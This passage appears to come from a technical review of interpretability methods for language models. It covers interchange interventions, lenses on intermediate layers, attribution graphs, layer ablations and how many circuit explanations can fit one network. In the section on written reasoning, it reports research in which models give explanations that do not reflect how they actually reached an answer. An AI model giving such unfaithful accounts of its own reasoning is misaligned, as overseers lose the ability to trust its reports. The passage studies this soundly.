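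When the variable was the letter of the correct option, even exchanging the whole vector achieved 100% at the best layer. This provides little evidence about the intermediate steps, because the vector at the last token must eventually hold the answer. A variable is more informative when exchanging it should produce an answer different from both the base input's and the source input's.

The carried 1 is such a variable. In 17+25, the last digits add up to 12, so written addition carries a 1 and gives 42. In 30+47 there is nothing to carry. If the researcher puts the carry from 30+47 into the run on 17+25, the answer should be 32. DAS achieved an IIA of only 65% at Llama's best layer. Mueller and colleagues describe the results of all the methods in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as no better than chance. These models may not use a carry, or they may represent it in a non-linear form that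 rotations can't isolate. The failure also shows that learning a rotation does not produce a high IIA for every plausible variable, which is mildly reassuring about DAS.

### How language models track beliefs

The most detailed recent example is *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), which uses short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of the characters believes a container holds. If Bob did not see Carla fill the cup, the correct answer to a question about what he believes it holds is "unknown". The main experiments used Llama 3 70B, with 80 correctly answered cases per test.

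Their processing model for characters who can't see each other has four steps:

1. Mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Store the marks of the character and the container at the drink's position, together with the drink's own mark.
3. When the question asks about a character and a container, use their marks to find the matching drink, and retrieve that drink's mark.
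4. Use the drink's mark to find its position again, and retrieve the word.

The researchers call the last two steps lookbacks, because attention heads at the end of the prompt use a stored label to find information earlier in the text. The fourth step seems redundant at first, because the model could retrieve "coffee" directly instead of first retrieving the mark "second".

To test this, they replaced the vector at the base's final token, a colon, with the one from the source. In their example, the base's answer is "coffee", the second drink in its story. The source reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its answer is "tea", the first drink. If the vector holds the word, the exchange should change the answer to "tea". If it holds only the mark "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base's story and answer "beer", which is not the correct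 answer to either question. In layers 34 to 52, the exchange produced "beer". After layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to replace the mark with the word between layers 52 and 56.

This is strong evidence, because a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer so consistently. However, each story has only two drinks, so any exchange that made the model choose the other drink would also produce "beer". Stories with three or more drinks would give a stricter test.

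To test the second step, the researchers used a source that was the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order, so coffee was now the first drink. They replaced coffee's vector in the base with its vector from the source, and did the same for beer. Each position kept its word but received the other position's marks. The processing model predicts that the question will now lead to the wrong drink, and this happened most reliably in layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers, the exchange had little effect because the vectors mainly held the words themselves.

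Sometimes the processing model predicts that an exchange will change the answer only if the researcher also holds other activations fixed. Reversing the marks at the characters and containers should not change the answer, because the new marks spread to both the drinks and the question, where they still match. If the researcher keeps the drinks' vectors fixed, the question receives new marks but the drinks keep the old ones, and the network should choose the wrong drink. Prakash and colleagues found this effect in layers 20 to 34, and only when they kept the drinks' vectors fixed. An exchange without this step would not have revealed the marks, so a failed test may mean that the researcher changed both copies of a value that the network compares.

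They used similar reasoning for stories that state whether one character can see the other. In the source story, the character could see the other's actions, and in the base story, the character could not. Exchanging the vectors of the sentence stating this changed the model's output from "unknown" to the correct drink in layers 10 to 23. Exchanging the vectors of the question and answer did so after layer 31. Between these ranges, only exchanging both sets together worked. This fits a lookback in which the sentence and the question hold matching labels. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what information the model retrieves in this step.

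The researchers also report results for two other models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and for a second set of stories. The main tests use only simple stories for which the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain the errors that language models make about beliefs.

### Can an exchange create a new pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that exchanging a direction can change the answer in the predicted way even if the network never uses that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and its output is

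$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the number. The first unit also holds it but is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second unit could affect the output but is dormant, meaning its value is 0 on every input.

If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Exchanging the first two units completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. But exchanging only the direction that weights these two units equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output. The source exceeds the base by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, and adding that much of $v$ to the base gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction held x. This happens because the disconnected unit differs by 4 between the two inputs, and the exchange adds half of that difference to the dormant unit. Since this works for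 every pair of numbers, the IIA is 100%.

Feed-forward blocks allow many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway in a task where the model chooses between the names Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name comes first, so exchanging it should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the average preference for the correct name has disappeared, and a larger value means it has reversed.

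| Exchanged activation | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Share of answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

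Exchanging the whole block had no useful effect, but exchanging one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part. The small network predicts this pattern. Makelov and colleagues do not reject the method altogether. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine and support it with further experiments on the attention heads that read it.

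Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that activations on real inputs usually vary partly along disconnected directions. A direction that correctly represents a variable may therefore include a disconnected part, and removing that part may weaken the direction's effect. In their view, Makelov and colleagues have found a fact about how networks represent information, not an error in the method.

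They illustrate this with the third unit of the copying network, which both sides regard as genuine. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same base and source as before, they calculate that exchanging the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction. But Makelov and colleagues define exchanges for directions of length 1, and the remainder is shorter than that. After it is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

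The reply's objection to the GPT-2 experiment is more convincing. The direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of the answers, while Wu and colleagues report that the model is 91.6% accurate. They interpret such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their other measure by arguing that several components often share a signal. A component that removes half of the preference will seldom change the answer alone, but three such components together could.

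Both sides agree on what the intervention does but disagree about what it explains. The warning is justified for someone who wants to know which steps a network takes on ordinary inputs. The copying network never produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1) by itself, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it normally copies a number. Requiring a high IIA would have excluded the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block, but not the one in the copying network.

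A researcher can guard against this by also exchanging the whole vector, which is a state the network actually produces. If a single direction has a large effect and the whole vector has none, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. In the belief-tracking study, exchanging either selected directions or whole residual-stream vectors at the final token gave the predicted answers, so the objection is weak for those results.

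## Establishing the order of the steps

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might retrieve Texas without using it for the answer. To show that the first step comes before the second and supplies its input, a researcher needs evidence that the model represents Texas before Austin and that changing the representation of Texas changes the answer.

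The architecture of models like GPT-2 helps establish the order of the steps, because an activation can affect only later layers, at the same token position or later ones. So if changing one activation changes another, the first must come earlier. But a representation of Texas may also appear before one of Austin without contributing to it.

### Reading intermediate layers through the output vocabulary

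The simplest way to follow an answer through the layers is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described in 2020. It takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final normalization and token-scoring matrix to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. In the notation of Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, slightly simplified, the calculation is

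$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the output matrix and $p_\ell$ gives a probability for each token. If the most probable token at the end of the Dallas prompt were "Texas" in layer 18 and "Austin" from layer 24 onwards, the reading would fit the two-step account.

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores words in the format that the output matrix reads. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the output matrix used the first as the score for "Texas" and the second as the score for "Ohio". If an early layer stores Texas as (0, 1) and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the logit lens gives "Ohio" for the early layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.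 In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, its readings were uninterpretable before layer 21. A word may therefore first appear in the logit lens well after the network computed it.

The tuned lens corrects for the change of format by fitting a separate linear map for each layer, so that its readings match the model's final output as closely as possible. This improves its predictions of the output but can hide the order of the steps. If activations that represent Texas usually lead to the answer "Austin", a map trained to predict the answer is most accurate when it translates them directly to "Austin". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate result.

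Their alternative is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They calculate how a small change to the vector at one layer would change the final vectors at the same and later positions, and average the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, which they insert before the output matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ would swap the numbers, so (0, 1) would become (1, 0) and the lens would give "Texas". The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing to read or the lens misses what is there.

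### Two-step recall

Language models often fail to combine two facts that they can recall separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Press and colleagues (2023) with naming this failure the compositionality gap. The following year, several groups, including Yang and colleagues, found evidence that models recall the intermediate fact internally. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) note in *Hopping Too Late* that these studies did not follow the information across layers and positions, and set out to do so.

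They built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. To exclude prompts the model could answer by a shortcut, they dropped a prompt if the model also gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". The same filter would remove the Dallas prompt if the model still answered "Austin" when the words "the state containing" were deleted from the prompt.

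The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find the layer where each name first appears. They copied a vector into a second prompt that listed names with short descriptions, then let the model continue the text. If the vector encoded John Lennon, the model might write his name and describe him. Patchscopes found names in early layers where the output matrix did not rank them highly. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared when the model answered correctly, and the share of prompts in which it appeared at all.

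| Model (layers) | Lennon, at the word "Imagine" | Lennon, at the last word | Ono, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |

In all the models, the intermediate name appears at the end of the first fact several layers before the answer appears at the end of the prompt. This fits a sequence in which early layers find Lennon, attention carries the result to the last position, and later layers find Ono. The middle column fits less well, because in LLaMA 2 13B and LLaMA 3 70B, Lennon appears at the last position later than Ono does, on average. This doesn't refute the sequence, since the averages come from different sets of prompts and the information may travel in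 a form that Patchscopes can't decode. Patchscopes may also place a step too early, because the second run gives the model more layers to finish identifying the person.

Biran and colleagues then examined prompts for which the model knew both facts but gave the wrong answer. They suspected that the model had found the intermediate name so late that none of the remaining layers held the second fact. To test this, they used back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and reruns the model from there. For 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

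This supports the idea that some failures come from running out of suitable layers. But a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one of them counted. A comparison with the same number of arbitrary disturbances would show how much of the improvement depends on the order of the layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* later found a related problem, in which the model retrieves the intermediate fact correctly but its higher layers often don't use it.

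### Changing the intermediate result

Gurnee and colleagues tested dependence directly on Claude models, which their employer Anthropic develops. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace spider with ant, they calculated how much of each word's J-lens direction the vector contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. For example, amounts of 5 for spider and 0.5 for ant would become 0.5 for spider and 5 for ant. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

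Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the predicted answer the most probable in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The successes are good evidence of dependence, but the failures are harder to interpret because the model may have used a direct association, or its representation of the concept may not match the direction for any single word.

Even a successful swap might insert the answer instead of an earlier result, because the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6". To test this, the researchers compared swaps of intermediate concepts with swaps of answers over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swaps worked by inserting the answer, both kinds would take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% in Sonnet 4.5. The equivalent finding for the Dallas prompt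 would be that replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" in one range of layers, and that only replacing Austin has an effect in the layers after it.

A chain of three steps gave a similar result. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the final position, the sum 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking first, about 71% of the way through the network. The product 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer 49 reached the top only in the last layers. All three values started climbing the ranking together, so the depth at which each first appeared would not have shown the order of the steps. Exchanging activations confirmed that each value mattered at the depths where it appeared in the lens.

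### Attribution graphs

Swapping one concept tests a step that the researcher already has in mind. Attribution graphs map many steps at once for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them from a replacement model, in which simpler components take over the work of the feed-forward blocks. These components are features, which are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. Each feature reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones:

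$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

The first equation gives the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The second adds up the contributions to the feed-forward output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$. Training brings this output as close as possible to the original block's output while penalizing using many features at once.

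The largest replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most probable token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the remaining errors back in and keep the attention weights and normalization at their original values. The output then matches the original's exactly, and each feature's input becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and errors. These contributions are the edges of the graph. An edge between two features equals the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one.

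The table shows how the inputs to a feature that promotes "Austin" might look, with invented numbers.

| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital-city feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Dallas feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Here the model uses Texas but also has a weak direct association between Dallas and Austin. The size of an edge doesn't fully determine the effect of removing it. If the feature's threshold is 2.5, removing the Texas edge lowers the total to 2.0 and switches the feature off, while removing the direct edge from Dallas leaves it active at 3.5. Removing the Dallas feature itself could have a larger effect, because the Texas feature may depend on it.

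A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group what remains by hand, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The graph describes the replacement model, so its steps are hypotheses about the original. To test them, researchers change the original network's activations along a feature's direction and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the Dallas prompt, they could suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones, which should weaken the "Austin" feature and change the answer to "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such tests generally agreed qualitatively with their graphs, with some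 deviations. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, lets other researchers build graphs and run these interventions.

Attribution graphs also leave out part of the computation. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph shows what information moves between positions but not why it moves. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", starting from the letter N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The error terms have no inputs, so a graph cannot trace any step hidden in them. A feature's layer can also be a misleading guide to when a step occurs. If the original network builds up a value over five layers, a single feature in the first of them may represent the whole process.

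Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says only that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. According to Knowledge Atlas, a third-party summary of the research, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight, and features that suppress an output are particularly hard to interpret. If that figure is right, the published examples are probably clearer than the result for a typical prompt.

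### A shared workspace for intermediate results

If a network can use its representation of Texas to answer a question about the state's capital, it should also be able to use that representation to answer questions about the governor or largest city. Global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, offers one explanation for this flexibility. It holds that the brain consists of many specialized processors that mostly work separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory that makes predictions about neurons.

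Gurnee and colleagues investigated whether language models have something that works similarly, without taking a position on whether the models have experiences. Their candidate is the J-space, the part of an activation that a small number of J-lens directions (usually up to 25) can express. They tested several predictions, mainly on Sonnet 4.5.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents of the workspace | Replace the concept it is about to name, changing only the J-space part or only the rest | The new concept reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest |
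| Many processes can use the same contents | Apply one swap, such as France for China, to questions about capitals, languages and so on | The predicted answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap of double strength |
| Routine processing does not need the workspace | Swap Spanish for French while the model reads a Spanish passage | Answers about the language changed on nearly every trial, but the model continued the passage in Spanish |
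| Capacity is limited | Present lists of unrelated words | About six of the words were present at a time |
| Contents enter in an all-or-none way | Mix the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions | Early layers followed the mixture, but from 38% depth onwards activations settled near one country |

The second result is the weakest. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose J-lens directions were hardly active to begin with. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens misses.

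The researchers also checked whether the J-space is special or just one of many places that hold the intermediate result. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens and divided it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the J-space in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

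Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accept many of the parallels but point out differences. In the brain, signals travel back and forth between regions and can sustain a thought, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. They also wanted stronger evidence of all-or-none entry, and the experiment with mixed country names was run after their first draft. The estimate of 25 active directions exceeds the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although several directions may belong to one idea. Anthropic invited the commentary, which also includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

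The results about routine processing are the most useful for tracing processing steps, because they show that a lens can miss a quantity the network is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no character counts. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the model had to state the length of a line, the counts appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

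### Deleting and swapping layers

Some researchers have looked for an order of processing that holds for any text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on text from a large public collection. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one. However, deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia models.

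From these results and further measurements, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they propose four stages:

1. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest there.
2. The next layers build up features of the text. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. From about the middle, many components jointly turn features into predictions. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common and are most numerous about 85% of the way through.
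4. The last layers adjust the prediction. Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them.

The evidence for the second stage is partly ambiguous because the logit lens often can't decode relevant information from early layers even when it is present. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once, and that certain kinds of token may go through the stages differently.

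The order of the middle layers may matter for some predictions even though swapping them has little effect on average. The averages are taken over ordinary text, where few predictions need two dependent steps. If only 2% of tokens required one layer to finish before the next began, swapping those layers could make every one of those predictions wrong and lower accuracy by just two percentage points. Gurnee and colleagues observed a similar contrast when they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position. Most predictions on ordinary text changed little, but when they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.

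### Why a layer is not a stage

A layer's many attention heads and thousands of neurons work at the same time, across every position in the prompt. Some parts of a layer may look up the state at the word "Dallas" while others detect at the last position that the sentence asks for a capital, since neither operation has to wait for the other. The dependent steps, finding the state and then its capital, can also take place at different positions, as they appear to in Biran and colleagues' experiments.

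A single step may also spread over several layers. Biran and colleagues blocked attention in seven neighbouring layers at once to interrupt the transfer of information to the last position, because earlier work had shown that such transfers take place over many layers.

The depth of a step also varies between inputs. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. For example, one prompt might produce its intermediate result at layer 5 and its answer at layer 12, while a harder prompt produces them at layers 14 and 21. Both prompts follow the same order, but no single boundary between layers separates the two steps in both, because the harder prompt's first step comes after the easier prompt's answer. Averaging over prompts can even reverse the apparent order, as Slobodkin and colleagues found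 for grammatical labels in BERT. It is therefore safer to establish the order within each prompt and then count how many prompts share it.

### Comparison with human processing times

A transformer runs all its layers for every token, but the depth at which its answer settles can vary. Hu and colleagues examined whether this depth relates to how difficult people find the same question. Some of their questions have a competing wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is much better known. At each layer, they used the logit lens to calculate the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

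Suppose the differences over six layers are −0.5, −2, −1, 0.5, 2 and 3. The model first favours Chicago, most strongly at layer 2, and favours Springfield from layer 4 onwards. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the model consistently prefers the correct answer, here 4. Their "change of mind" measures how far the model moves away from its strongest preference for the wrong answer:

$$\text{CoM} = \min(0, \Delta_L) - m$$

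where $\Delta_L$ is the difference at the last layer and $m$ is the lowest difference at any layer. The result here is 0 − (−2) = 2. If the model never prefers the wrong answer, the measure is zero.

The tests covered 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion weights. Decisions generally came later when there was a strong competing answer. Changes of mind were also generally larger, except on questions about logic and gender stereotypes. Medium-sized models showed the clearest changes of mind. On the questions about capitals, GPT-2 preferred the wrong answer throughout, while the largest Llama model always preferred the right one.

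In a second experiment, the researchers used measures from the layers to predict human data, including accuracy, response times and, when people typed the name of a capital, their use of the backspace key. Adding how preferences changed across layers improved the predictions over those from the final layer or a single intermediate layer. Larger models were not always better predictors. Hu and colleagues also cite Kuribayashi and colleagues, who found that earlier layers better predict how long people look at a word, while later layers better predict slower brain responses.

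These correlations suggest that people and models find some of the same inputs difficult, but they don't show that both take the same steps in the same order. An obscure capital city could be hard for both just because it rarely appears in text. Stronger evidence would come from changing a particular step, as Sternberg did in his reaction-time experiments, and finding that delays in people match shifts in depth in the model.

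### Written steps and internal steps

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" and then "The capital of Texas is Austin", the order on the page is obvious. The model can also use what it has written. Once it has written "Texas", the word enters the first layer as an input, so the second step can use every layer. This resembles back-patching, except that no one has to choose the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space contents harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on mathematical word problems much less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its own text.

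The steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer, because it can compute an intermediate result without writing it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in later layers, although neither appeared in the text. Even when a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", it must still retrieve Texas internally, and the sentence doesn't show how.

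A model can also give reasons for an answer that it reached in another way. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier research in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method, which used parallel routes. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 first chose between pairs of options, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. The researchers then wrote the beginning of its answer, selecting the option it had not preferred. The model argued for that option in 88% of cases. It can't have reached the choice through those arguments, because the researchers had made the choice for it.

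A researcher can test whether a written step affects the answer by editing the text. If the model has written "Dallas is in Texas" and uses that step, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the answer remains "Austin", the model may have retrieved it directly from "Dallas", or it may have corrected the error. Also replacing the internal activations for Texas with those for California would help distinguish these explanations.

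## When several decompositions fit the same network

Replacing an activation that represents Texas can show that a network uses it, but a different set of steps might pass the same test. A decomposition consists of the proposed steps and an alignment map, a function that matches each variable to the part or direction of the activations that represents it. Researchers call a decomposition identifiable if it is the only one compatible with the available evidence.

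In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. The formula $y = (a+b)x$ is not identifiable. If $y$ is always 5 times $x$, then $a$ and $b$ could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 4, and more data can't show which pair is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. It counts two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

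### Weak evidence and redundant pathways

Sometimes two decompositions fit because the evidence is too weak to distinguish them. For example, with (1, 2, 3) as the base, the source (4, 5, 6) doesn't distinguish the two orders of addition, but the source (4, 6, 9) does.

Better evidence doesn't single out one decomposition if the network has redundant pathways that each suffice. Suppose a network computes both (x+y)+z and x+(y+z) and outputs the larger result. On (1, 2, 3), both pathways give 6. Setting either result to zero leaves the output at 6, and setting both to zero makes it 0. If a researcher replaces x+y in the first pathway with its value from (4, 6, 9), the network outputs 13. Replacing y+z in the second pathway with its value from (4, 6, 9) instead makes the output 16. Both decompositions pass this test, and each correctly describes part of the network.

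The failures would identify this network because they would all occur when the source has the smaller sum. For example, with the source (0, 0, 0), exchanging x+y lowers the first pathway's result to 3, but the network still outputs 6 because of the second pathway.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a similar case in a full-sized language model. While the model reasons in writing, several pathways add the answer to the residual stream in parallel, each taking information from a different part of the text, such as the question or the reasoning so far.

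### Compensation after an ablation

A network can also look redundant when it isn't. McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found that other layers of a language model can compensate after an ablation. They illustrate this with a component that has the value $x = u$ and a later component that adds $f$ to it:

$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

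If $u$ is 6, the first component normally supplies the whole output and the second supplies nothing. When a researcher sets $x$ to zero, $f$ becomes 6 and the output is still 6, so the ablation wrongly suggests that the first component is irrelevant.

They contrast this with erasure, in which the later component always cancels the earlier one ($f = -x$). The output is then 0 before and after the ablation, so the first component really has no effect on it.

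A researcher can distinguish compensation from redundancy by holding the second component at its value from the normal run while ablating the first. In the compensating network, $f$ stays at 0 and the output falls to 0. In the network with two adding pathways, the second pathway already held 6, so the answer stays at 6.

### Searching small networks exhaustively

To find out how many explanations pass the field's usual tests, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two simple algorithms compute XOR.

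| a | b | a or b | a and b | a without b | b without a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if only the first is true. The other computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", and outputs 1 if either is true.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from circuits. They tested every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network removed, and 85 made no errors.

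They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation. Suppose a neuron's activations for the four rows of the table are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if values above 0.5 count as true, and "a and b" if only values above 1.5 do. An interpretation also had to be consistent with how each neuron's value depends on the neurons before it. Even so, the circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

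The other search started from two algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate results with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. It found 159 such placements, with at least one for each algorithm, so a perfect IIA did not single out one algorithm or one location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

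The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one unimportant connection. XOR also provides very weak evidence because, apart from small random noise, it has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four operations.

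More varied data didn't remove the problem. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The full network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit.

Evidence from language models is more limited because nobody can list all their circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the problem seems to persist in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative groups that sufficed were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This suggests that confident answers are better to analyze first.

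Even when researchers agree on the algorithm, it may remain unclear where the network implements it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and processing model can have more than one alignment map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly notes that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

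### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses rotations as its alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, however complicated.

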